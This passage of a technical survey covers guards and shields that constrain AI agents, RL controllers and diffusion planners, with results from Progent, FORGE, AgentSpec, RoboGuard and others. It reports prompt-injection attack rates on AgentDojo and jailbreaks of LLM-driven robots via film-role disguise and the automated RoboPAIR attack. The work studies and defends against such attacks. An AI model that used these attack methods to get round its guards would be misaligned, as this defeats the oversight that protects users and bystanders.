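| FORGE | Stored facts, users' roles and the events that may have influenced the call | The agent gets an explanation |
| LeanGuard | Stored facts and the order and timing of earlier events | The agent gets the broken rule and a hint |

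Progent can't ban the cancellation of flown flights for all bookings at once, because a cancellation call contains a booking number but not the flight's status. Once the agent has learned that a particular flight departed, Progent can forbid the cancellation of that booking.

Progent therefore has a language model write rules for each task and update them as the agent learns more. This creates a risk that misleading text will persuade the model to grant too much. To control it, an SMT solver compares the set of calls allowed by the current rules, *A*(*P*), with the set allowed by the proposed ones, *A*(*P′*). The update takes effect automatically only if

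*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't. Any other update needs approval. If a customer asks only for a summary of a booking, the first rules might allow the agent to read that booking and nothing else. Should the model later propose to allow cancellations, the solver will find a call that only the new rules permit and hold the update for approval.

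On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on office, banking and travel agents, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in that test, so the result depended on the quality of the model's rules, not on the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer's work stays manageable.

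Limiting an agent to the calls a task needs is different from enforcing a company's policy. In LeanGuard's comparison on τ²-bench, a forbidden call took effect in 2.6% of runs with Progent and 2.0% of runs with no guard, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison favours LeanGuard because its own rules define which calls are forbidden.

In AgentSpec, a rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The ban on cancelling flown flights could be

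```
rule @flown_flight
trigger cancel_reservation
check has_flown_flight
enforce stop
end
```

A programmer writes the function `has_flown_flight`, which can look up the flight's status. The response `stop` prevents the cancellation, but a weaker response that only prompts the model to reconsider its plan still lets the model cancel.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on household tasks for a simulated robot. With the rules in place, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants. This protects laptops, but it prevents the robot from pouring onto any safe object that the programmer forgot to list. OpenAI's o1 model wrote a second set of rules, which caught 71% of the risky cases, and 96% of the cases those rules flagged were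 risky.

FORGE's rules can also refer to how one event influenced another. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph and links each event to later ones that may depend on it. In a coding assistant, for example, it blocks the agent from publishing code until security scanners have passed every recent edit. A scan that ran before an edit doesn't count for that edit. FORGE has no built-in operators for time, so anyone writing a rule such as a limit of three refunds a day has to handle timestamps by hand.

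FORGE errs on the side of including unnecessary dependency links, which can block harmless calls, rather than missing links, which can hide violations. Because a language model reads the whole conversation before it writes, FORGE treats each new message as depending on everything in that conversation. One suspicious document can then affect every later action, so the policy's author has to decide how much to block.

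The researchers compared two policies for checking tool calls on AgentDojo. One blocked every consequential call after the agent had read untrusted text, and the other checked whether the user had asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. All three configurations in the table also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
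|---|---|---|
| No guard | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Block consequential calls after untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Check the request and the source of the target | 0.9% | 62.5% |

FORGE enforced both policies with the same program, so the difference of 29 points in completed tasks comes from the rules.

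## Limiting a controller to actions proved safe

After a guard refuses a tool call, an agent can usually try something else, but a controller steering a vehicle can't pause to do that. An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a position where every later action breaks one, as when a car nears a cliff too fast to stop. A shield therefore has to determine in advance which actions leave a safe way to continue.

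Most of the controllers discussed here use reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive a numerical reward after each one, and adjust to increase their return, the total reward over a run. Without a shield, such a controller learns to avoid crashes partly from its own crashes during training.

### Solving a game against the environment

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot-water tank. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, with G for "always" and X for "at the next step", two of the rules are

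```
G(level < 100)
G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
```

The second means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds.

Building the shield also takes a model of the environment, but the model can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. Here it contains the possible flows and nothing about energy use, which the controller has to learn for itself. A program combines the rules and the model into a game. The environment chooses the flows, the system chooses the valve setting, and the system loses if it ever breaks a rule. The program then works backward:

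1. It marks every state that breaks a rule as lost.
2. It marks a state as lost if the environment can force the game from there into a lost state, whatever the system does.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no more lost states.
4. In each remaining state, it allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

Suppose the valve is open and the level is a whole number of litres. If the valve must stay open for one more second, a level of 98 litres is already unsafe, because 2 litres may flow in and none out. With two seconds left, 96 litres is unsafe, and with three seconds left, 94 is. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, well before any overflow. The full game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

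Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded controller never breaks the rules and always has at least one action available. The proof holds no matter how badly the controller has learned, but only while the real tank behaves in a way the model allows.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A shield can act before the controller chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions. This resembles the token mask in grammar-constrained decoding. Or it can act after the controller chooses, letting safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones. Replacement also works with a controller that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

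If the shield replaces actions during training, the designer can either penalize the controller for the action it proposed or give that action the reward its replacement earned. With the second option, the controller may keep proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them. Neither option guarantees that the trained controller is safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay on after training.

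Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues surveyed 47 works in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and compared these approaches on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. They also tested projection, which moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. All the methods kept the controller safe. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, and a penalty for each intervention improved training further. Two small tasks are not enough to show which approach is best in general. For example, offering the controller a list of safe actions works poorly if the program can verify only one or two in the time available, because the controller then has little to explore.

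### When the best safe strategy survives

The water-tank shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation. It therefore allows every strategy that is safe against everything the environment can do in the model, including the best such strategy. If the model is exact, the shield reduces performance no more than the safety rule itself does.

A coarser model makes the shield forbid more safe actions. If the tank's sensor reported the level only in bands of 10 litres, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve anywhere from 90 to 99 litres, although opening it at 90 to 93 is safe. Worst-case assumptions have a similar effect. The model allows for seconds in which no water flows out. If at least half a litre in fact flowed out every second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it. In both cases the shield is sound but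 not permissive. Krasowski and colleagues treat this as normal, since a program can verify only some of the safe actions.

The controller may also fail to find the best strategy that the shield allows. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. Only one version of the shielded robot found the shortest path. It submitted a ranked list of three actions at each step and received no penalty when the shield rejected some of them. The other versions settled on longer paths because of how they learned, since the same safety rule applied to all of them.

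### Choosing how much extra risk to allow

Where other drivers or robots move unpredictably, a worst-case game may leave no safe action at all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use probabilities instead. For each action, a program computes the risk, meaning the probability of a later violation if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

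δ × risk(action) ≤ risk(safest action),

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. At δ = 1 only the safest action passes, at 0.5 an action may be twice as risky as the safest, and at 0 the shield blocks nothing. If the safest action has no risk, any δ above 0 admits only actions without risk. The safest action always passes, so the controller never runs out of options.

Suppose a robot carries a parcel across an airport in two legs. On each leg it can take a short route, which takes 5 minutes and has a 10% chance of a collision, or a long route, which takes 10 minutes and has a 2% chance. (Acceptable risks would be far lower in practice.) A delivery earns 30 points minus one per minute, and a collision ends the trip with 0 points. Before the first leg, the risks are

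short: 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8%

long: 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%.

Before the second leg, they are 10% and 2%. A controller that maximizes its return then behaves as follows:

| δ | Routes taken | Chance of no collision | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long, long | 96.0% | 9.60 |
| 0.3 | Short, long | 88.2% | 13.23 |
| 0.1 | Short, short | 81.0% | 16.20 |

At δ = 0.3, the short route passes on the first leg because 0.3 × 11.8% is 3.54%, which is below the safest route's risk of 3.96%. It fails on the second leg because 0.3 × 10% is 3%, which is above the safest route's risk of 2%. The short route is equally dangerous on both legs, but before the first leg both routes' totals also include the unavoidable risk still ahead, which makes the short route's relative risk smaller.

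*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a programming library that uses a fixed limit on risk instead of a ratio. This limit doesn't cap the risk of the whole trip either. With a limit of 12%, the short route passes on both legs, at 11.8% and 10%, yet a trip that uses it twice has a 19% chance of a collision. The 11.8% is calculated as if the robot will be as careful as possible after the first leg, but the robot then takes the short route again. When no action meets the limit, TempestPy allows the least risky one.

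Now suppose the rule caps a trip's total risk at 12%. The best pair of routes within this limit is one short and one long, which returns 13.23 instead of 16.20, so the rule itself lowers the return by 2.97 points. A shield with δ = 1 satisfies the rule but lowers the return to 9.60, and over-blocking accounts for the further 3.63 points.

Avoiding that loss requires tracking how much more risk a run is allowed to take. *ProSh* (2025) tracks this with a cost budget and adjusts the probabilities of the controller's actions to stay within it. It needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on a learned estimate of future costs becoming accurate.

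*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves how little such a shield needs to give up. For every controller that meets a risk limit *p*, the shield allows a near copy that differs from it by at most

ε = *e* / (*e* + *p* − *r*),

where *r* is the lowest computed risk at the start and *e* is the largest error in the computed risks. The proof mixes the original controller with a small share of a safe one. In the airport example, *p* is 12% and *r* is 3.96%. With an error of 0.1 percentage points, ε is about 1.2%. It grows as the limit approaches the lowest achievable risk.

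### Pac-Man, forklifts and the size of the model

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. The shield looked ten steps ahead. The table covers 300 training games per maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, no shield → shield | Games won, no shield → shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 → 535 | 4% → 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 → 254 | 4% → 40% |
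| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 → −41 | 1% → 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 → 340 | 0% → 0% |

Three or four ghosts can surround the player in ways that a ten-step look-ahead doesn't reveal in time. A short horizon therefore lets through actions that turn out to be fatal, which is the opposite of the effect of a coarse worst-case model. The scores also come from training, when an unshielded player keeps getting caught as it explores, so they don't measure how good the finished controllers were.

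Computing the shields took between 10 minutes and five and a half hours. The computation was feasible only because the safety model ignored the dots, which reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². A shield may not have to cover every state. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of completed runs from 16% to 71%, and shielding more crossings had little further effect.

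TempestPy now connects shields to the usual reinforcement learning software, but Pranger and Könighofer identify modelling as the remaining work. Someone has to describe the environment in a specialized language, leave out what doesn't matter for safety, and write a function that matches each observation to a state of the model. The library generates models automatically only for a set of small grid worlds. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a review by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), describes a tension between how faithful a model is, how much computation it needs and what kind of guarantee it can support.

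### Listing bad actions by hand

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, use no model. They call an action non-permissible if it can't be part of an optimal strategy, and treat unsafe actions as a special case. (The term is unrelated to a permissive guard.) The designer lists some of these actions by hand, and the shield replaces them.

In a driving simulator, for instance, the shield reverses any steering toward the edge of the road when the car is more than halfway from the centre to that edge. With this shield, the controller learned the task in 40 episodes, or training runs, while an unshielded one struggled to learn it at all. The shielded controller needed 200 episodes to learn to balance a pole on a cart, while the unshielded one hadn't finished learning after 500. In the video game FlappyBird, the shield reduced training only from 1,750 episodes to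 1,550, but this saved more than 20 hours.

The shield also led to better final performance than either a precomputed shield or one that simulated future steps. That comparison partly reflects a difference in learning methods, because the version with the precomputed shield credited rewards to the action the controller proposed instead of the one it carried out. The pole-balancing rules left out the cart's position, although the controller could fail by letting the cart go too far to one side.

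The guarantee is much weaker than the one for the water tank. It covers only single actions, so a vehicle may turn too late to overcome its momentum, as Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge. They also limit their analysis to environments without randomness. The list includes actions merely thought to be useless, so a designer who wrongly includes a good one makes the best strategy unavailable.

### Shields that reason over noisy sensors

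The shields described so far treat the current state as known. Probabilistic logic shields, introduced by Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, work with uncertain readings in ProbLog, the language that PL-Guard uses for conversations. In their driving example, a neural network puts the chance of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and a rule gives a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car accelerates into one. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability

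1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

The shield multiplies the probability of each action by its chance of being safe, then renormalizes:

new(*a*) = old(*a*) × safe(*a*) / Σ [old(*b*) × safe(*b*)],

where the sum runs over all actions *b*. If the controller would have accelerated half the time, that action gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. The other actions have a combined weight of at most 0.5, so the car still accelerates at least 0.14/0.64, or 22%, of the time, despite a 72% chance of a crash. This shield always makes the controller safer by its own estimate, but it is not a sound guard. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the leniency as a deliberate choice, because blocking actions outright limits exploration.

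The formula can also be used during training to calculate how a change in the controller would affect safety, so Yang and colleagues add a penalty for the risk that remains. They tested the combination on three simple games, including a car-racing game. With noisy sensors, the controller committed 51% fewer violations than one with no shield and 24.5% fewer than one with a conventional shield that rounded every reading to yes or no. Its returns were 4.5% and 6.5% higher, respectively.

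In the racing game, the conventional shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected grass next to the car but not the car's momentum, so the shield enforced a rule that didn't capture the danger. The probabilistic shield used the same sensors and halved the violations, probably because the controller could still learn from its mistakes.

Looking further ahead helps, but computation time rises steeply. In a Pac-Man-like game, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30% and slightly raised the return. Evaluating the rules once took 0.01 seconds with one step, 0.66 seconds with three and 27 seconds with four.

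### Judging several steps at once

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid that growth by shielding whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. A manoeuvre of ten steps that are each 98% safe is only about 82% safe overall. If *S*(*s*) is the chance of completing a manoeuvre safely from state *s*, then

*S*(*s*) = average of *p* × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *S*(*s′*)],

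where *p* is the chance that the next step is safe, *s′* is the state it leads to, and *b* is the chance that the manoeuvre ends there. The program learns *S* from experience, using the one-step safety values that a probabilistic logic shield already provides. It then reweights manoeuvres in the same way that the earlier shield reweights single actions.

The tests used LogiCity, a simulated city. On one map, the car repeated its previous action 30% of the time whatever the controller chose, which imitates momentum. All the methods learned to reach the goal by a nearly optimal route. Compared with the one-step shield, the new shield reduced violations during training by 75% when it learned *S* during that training, and by 98% when it had learned *S* beforehand.

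On a larger map, where the safe route was a long detour, the controller with the one-step shield never learned to reach the goal. An unshielded controller that chose single steps also failed to, so the shield's short horizon can't be the only reason. Compared with an unshielded controller that chose whole manoeuvres, the new shield reduced violations by 87% while also learning *S*. Both controllers solved the task.

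These gains came with no drop in return, but the result is an estimate, not a proof. Ascari and colleagues also assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors perfect, and people defined the four manoeuvres in advance.

### Vetting a language model's plans for a robot

A language model that directs a robot raises a different problem, because what counts as dangerous depends on the surroundings. Driving to a doorway is harmless on most days but not during an evacuation. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, which writes new temporal-logic rules for each situation:

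1. A designer supplies general rules in plain English, such as "do not harm others", and a description of the robot's functions.
2. A separate language model reads these along with the robot's current map of places and objects, reasons step by step, and writes constraints. One might be `G(!goto(region_1))`, which means "never go to region 1".
3. A program converts the constraints into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it, action by action.
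4. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out. If not, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that meets the constraints.

The model that writes the constraints never receives the user's request, so a malicious prompt can't influence it directly. The researchers wrote 70 prompts for seven kinds of harm, such as blocking an emergency exit or hitting a person, and tested each in three simulated environments. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the constraints. The table gives the percentage of attempts that led to a harmful plan.

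| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Request disguised as a film role | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| RoboPAIR, a program that refines prompts automatically | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| RoboPAIR with access to the constraints and the map | Not applicable | 5.2 |

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the generated constraints, so the remaining failures come from constraints that were missing or wrong. Some scenes, for example, required the language model to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. In a test in one office building, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate of attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when the model's output was also more random. Each check takes one call to the model and about 4,300 tokens.

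The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks with RoboGuard on. This is weak evidence that RoboGuard doesn't block safe actions, because the tasks were errands like counting chairs or inspecting a plant, which a reasonable safety rule would seldom restrict. A request to bring someone a hammer would have been a harder test.

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. The result with RoboGuard is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. In one trial, the prompt was to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot's sensors detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from that person. If the sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no basis for the constraint.

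## Correcting continuous outputs to satisfy constraints

Motor commands, planned paths and many designs consist of numbers, so a system can slightly adjust a proposal that violates a constraint instead of rejecting it or choosing from a list of safe actions. It usually does this by projection, which replaces the proposal with the nearest allowed output.

### A safety filter for one command

A safety filter corrects each command just before a machine carries it out. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, express the safety rule as a barrier function *h*, which is positive in safe states, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. In its simplest form, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

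minimize (*u* − *u*_proposed)² subject to (rate of change of *h*) ≥ −α × *h*,

where *u* is the command and α is a positive rate constant. The condition lets *h* shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. After *t* seconds, *h* is therefore at least e^(−α*t*) times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose a point moves at the commanded speed and must stay below position 1. Then *h* = 1 − *x*, which falls at rate *u* as the point advances. The condition becomes −*u* ≥ −α(1 − *x*), or

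*u* ≤ α(1 − *x*).

At position 0.8 with α = 1, the speed limit is 0.2. If the controller proposes 0.5, the filter reduces it to 0.2, the nearest permitted speed. A proposal of 0.1 would pass unchanged.

A larger constant lets the point move faster near the edge. The table assumes that the controller keeps proposing 0.5.

| α | Position where slowing begins | Speed allowed at 0.8 | Seconds from 0.8 to 0.9 |
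|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The rule itself permits any speed while the point is below position 1, so the delay at small α is over-blocking. But a large α is dangerous if the computer updates the command too rarely. With α = 5 and an update every half second, a point at 0.9 gets a speed of 0.5 and ends up at 1.15, past the limit. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for discrete time steps, *h*(next) ≥ (1 − α) × *h*(now), with α at most 1. This prevents the overshoot as long as the system predicts the next state correctly.

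Other filters start from a precomputed region in which the machine can remain safe indefinitely, and usually intervene only at the region's edge. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) adds one parameter that sets how aggressively such a filter intervenes.

### No safe command, or no progress

Unlike the point in the example, a vehicle can't stop instantly. If a car needs 10 metres to stop and a wall is 5 metres ahead, the optimization has no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests for where such conflicts between safety and actuator limits can't arise. As with the water tank, the designer has to keep the machine out of states that satisfy the constraints now but make a later violation unavoidable.

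A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose a round pillar stands directly between a robot and its goal, and the controller always proposes driving straight at the goal. The filter slows the robot as it approaches but adds no sideways motion, because that would take the command further from the proposal, so the robot stops at the pillar. A slight sideways nudge would free it, because part of the proposed motion would then carry it around the pillar. At a wide flat wall, a nudge wouldn't help, because the robot would slide back to the spot opposite the goal.

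*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, along with filtered systems that loop forever or move away without limit. The robot stops even though the rule and the filter both allow a route around the wall, because the filter corrects one command at a time and does not search for a route. A separate planner has to do that.

### The nearest allowed output may be a bad one

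Suppose two motors work best at 1 kilowatt each but may draw only 1 kilowatt in total. The second motor matters far more, so the loss from powers *a* and *b* is

(1 − *a*)² + 100(1 − *b*)².

Projection cuts both motors to 0.5, for a loss of 25.25. The best allowed setting gives about 0.01 to the first motor and 0.99 to the second, for a loss of 0.99. Projection counts equal cuts to either motor as the same distance, although cutting the second adds a hundred times as much loss. A designer who knows the relative losses can weight the distance to match, but often nobody has written them down.

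A controller that is still learning can adapt to the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, if the filter is exact, training with the filter on leads to the same long-run performance as optimizing directly under the safety rule. In the motor example, the controller could learn to output 0.01 and 0.99, which the filter would pass unchanged. A generator that has finished training can't adapt.

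### Projecting during generation or at the end

Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, project a diffusion model's sample after every denoising step:

new sample = nearest allowed point to (old sample + the model's correction + fresh noise).

The alternative is to let the model finish and project its output once. In a test on images of porous materials, the single projection visibly degraded the images. Repeated projection met the porosity requirement exactly, and the images were as good as those from a model that only received the required porosity as an input.

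In a path-planning test, repeated projection avoided new obstacles in every run on two maps. A conditional diffusion model succeeded in 77.1% of runs on one map and 53.3% on the other, and passing its finished paths to an optimizer didn't improve either rate. When a finished path runs through an obstacle, the optimizer may find no small change that fixes it, whereas repeated projection lets the model rearrange the rest of the path after each correction.

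The proof covers only convex sets, so these successes are not a guarantee. A set is convex if the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside it. Limits on speed or power usually define convex sets. When the set is convex, every proposal has exactly one nearest allowed point, and any local optimum a solver finds is that point.

The space around an obstacle is not convex, since a straight line between points on opposite sides can pass through the obstacle. This means the nearest allowed point may not be unique. For example, the centre of a round pillar is equally close to every point on its edge. A solver correcting a whole path may return a poor detour or find no allowed path. *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (2026) describes a workaround that replaces the allowed space near the current path with a convex region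 inside it. Every path in that region is allowed, but the region leaves out other allowed paths, such as those on the other side of the obstacle.

Convexity also doesn't guarantee a realistic result. *Conditional Diffusion Under Linear Constraints* (2026) gives the example of a model that produces the point (0, 5) three quarters of the time and (1, 1) or (−1, −1) an eighth of the time each. If the rule requires equal coordinates, the model should produce (1, 1) and (−1, −1) half the time each. Projecting finished samples would turn every (0, 5) into (2.5, 2.5), which the model never produces. Some methods that enforce the rule during denoising have a related problem, because (0, 5) is common and still pulls samples along the line of allowed points, even though it is forbidden.

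### Correcting the predicted plan instead of the noise

A rule about collisions applies to the finished plan, so a plan that is still partly noise need not obey it. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) argues that projecting noisy samples therefore restricts the model too much and lowers the quality of the plans. According to *HardFlow* (2025), early projection can also rule out better plans before the model finds them.

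*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies a barrier condition to the denoising steps, so the plan gradually moves into the allowed region and then stays there. At each step, a small optimization finds the change that meets this condition and is closest to the model's original one. But once a point on the path is in allowed space, it can't pass through an obstacle to reach a better position, so it may get trapped. Two variants reduce this problem by loosening the condition during the early steps.

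DiRecT leaves the noisy sample free to break the rule and works as follows at each step:

1. The diffusion model predicts the finished plan from the current noisy one.
2. A solver finds an allowed plan close to that prediction. It can also take the plan's cost into account, so the result need not be the nearest one.
3. The program shifts the noisy sample by a scaled version of the same correction, and denoising continues.

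The final plan is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints if the solver finds a solution at the last step. Giaretta and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated maze with two sets of added obstacles, called broad and narrow. They ran each method 100 times on each set, and a simple controller then followed each plan. Each table cell gives the broad result first.

| Method | Runs without collision, % | Steps inside obstacles | Task score | Seconds per plan |
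|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 / 0 | 45.9 / 103.9 | 1.60 / 1.60 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Projection at every step | 22 / 78 | 42.0 / 37.3 | 1.12 / 0.16 | 46 / 113 |
| SafeDiffuser | 4 / 0 | 66.3 / 278.9 | 1.19 / 0.74 | 149 / 510 |
| DiRecT | 97 / 94 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 1.50 / 1.62 | 18 / 98 |

Projection had the second-most safe runs, after DiRecT, but its task score fell by 90% on the narrow set. DiRecT lost little or no score, so most of projection's loss came from how it enforces the constraints, not from the obstacles.

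Projection reduces performance much less when the constraint is convex. In another test from the same paper, a model generated pairs of movements for pushing a block while staying within a speed limit. Adding projection to one existing method raised the share of movements within the limit from 59% to 100%. The task score fell from 0.907 to 0.890, and generation time rose from 0.14 to 0.49 seconds.

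Correcting a predicted result also works for protein design. Christopher, Seamann and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints*, correct the predicted protein structure and then add noise back before the next step. They report that every design met the bonding and geometric constraints, with no loss of structural diversity.

Sometimes only a simulator can determine whether a design is acceptable, for example when a material has to stretch in a specified way under load. *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) runs the simulator as part of the correction step. The user can choose how many rounds of correction to run, and more rounds bring the design closer to the target but take longer.

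### Allowed plans that break the rule when executed

Zhang and colleagues tested projection on a simulated one-legged robot with a limit on how fast its thigh joint could turn. Projection cut the total violation from 2.55 to zero in the plans, but only from 2.61 to 0.29 in the executed movements. The reward fell by about 1%, and each denoising step took 0.93 seconds instead of 0.0026.

Two methods that penalize violations without projecting took almost no extra time but left small violations in the plans. On a simulated swimmer, they led to fewer violations in execution than projection did (at most 0.02, against 0.61). The absence of violations in a plan is therefore a poor guide to what the machine will do. The difference between plans and execution may also explain why projection had no violations in Zhang and colleagues' maze tests, which scored the plans, but many in Giaretta and colleagues',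 which scored the execution. However, the obstacles also differed.

Projection makes such errors more likely because it puts corrected outputs on the edge of the allowed set. Suppose a model's outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the rule allows values up to 0.8. Projection moves 20% of them to exactly 0.8, where even a small error in execution can break the rule. In the model's distribution conditioned on the rule, which is also the target in grammar-constrained decoding, outputs would be spread evenly from 0 to 0.8.

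Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, get closer to this target by adding fresh noise after each correction and repeating the cycle, though their approximation leaves some bias. Another approach is to reweight the plans instead of moving them. Lakshminarayanan, Phadake and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*, multiply the probability of each plan by

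e^(−β × violation),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Allowed plans have no violation, so their probabilities keep the same ratios. Sampling from the new distribution takes a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and the system then checks four candidate plans at each control step. If none passes, it tries to improve them, and as a last resort it may act on a plan that failed. It is therefore not a sound guard.

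In simulation, a robot arm facing three layouts of new obstacles reached its goal without a violation in 82.7% of runs with reweighting, 71.3% with projection and 6% with no constraint applied. Reweighting took about 1.0 second per control step and projection 0.7.

A safety margin removed projection's disadvantage. When both methods treated the obstacles as 2.5 centimetres larger, projection had no violations, while reweighting averaged 0.07 violating steps per run. The projection method came from *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (2024), where it also needed a margin to succeed in more than half the runs. The margin blocks some positions that the rule allows, but in these tests that did less harm than the errors would have done without it.

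### Corrections that keep changing sides

A robot usually carries out the first action of a plan and then plans again. If each new plan starts from fresh noise, the nearest correction may send the robot to the left of an obstacle at one step and to the right at the next. Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz (2026), in *P3*, measured this on a cluttered course where each plan was too short to span the obstacles. With projection, the plans switched sides 12.4 times per run, and the robot reached the goal without a violation in 46% of runs. With DiRecT, it did so in 28% of runs, although DiRecT succeeded in at least 98% of runs in two mazes where a single plan was long enough to get around the obstacles.

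P3 keeps a group of candidate plans from one step to the next. At each step it adds some noise back to them, refines them, and favours those with the smallest violations. On the cluttered course it switched sides 7.7 times per run and succeeded 99% of the time. In the narrow maze it succeeded 85% of the time, against 91% for projection, but took 0.09 seconds per step instead of 27.

Running times also depend on the implementation. DiRecT took 0.47 seconds per step in that maze, compared with 98 seconds per plan in Giaretta and colleagues' similar test. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, though *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) also ran its combination of barrier functions and repeated projection on a physical robot arm.

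In another of Simsir and colleagues' mazes, an obstacle blocked the direct corridor and left only a detour. The training data contained the detour, but the unconstrained model rarely took it. Every method completed the maze without a violation in at most 24% of runs.

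## Trials in pricing, medicine, tax and finance

Researchers have also tested generative models combined with rule-based systems on commercial and professional work, such as setting prices and calculating tax. Some used simulations, which are informative only to the extent that they are realistic. Others used past or prepared cases with known answers, where nobody acted on the output. Measuring what happens when people rely on a system requires live use, and few such results have been published.

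| Job | What the model produces | Who wrote the rules | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing in an online shop | Weekly price and advertising budget | The researcher | Simulation |
| Pharmacy instructions | Dose, frequency and other details | Researchers and pharmacists | Past prescriptions, then live use |
| Chest X-ray reports | Findings and diagnoses | A language model, corrected by clinicians | Past X-rays |
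| Medical questions | Answers | A language model | Prepared questions |
| Damage reports on medical devices | Report chapters | Researchers working with an expert | Planted errors and six timed reports |
| Income tax | A program that calculates the tax | A language model, or people by hand | Invented cases |
| Financial penalties | A formal version of the law and the facts | A language model | Past enforcement cases |
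| Securities trading | Proposed trades | A language model, from a firm's written policies | None (design only) |

### Pricing in a simulated shop

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025) describes Chimera, an agent in which GPT-4o sets a shop's price and advertising budget each week. Each item costs the shop $50. The rules require a margin of at least 15%, cap the price at $150 and weekly advertising at $5,000, and limit how much either can change in a week. If a proposal breaks a rule, the guard adjusts it, for example by cutting a 60% price rise to 50%. A separate causal model predicts how each decision will affect profit and customers' trust in the following weeks.

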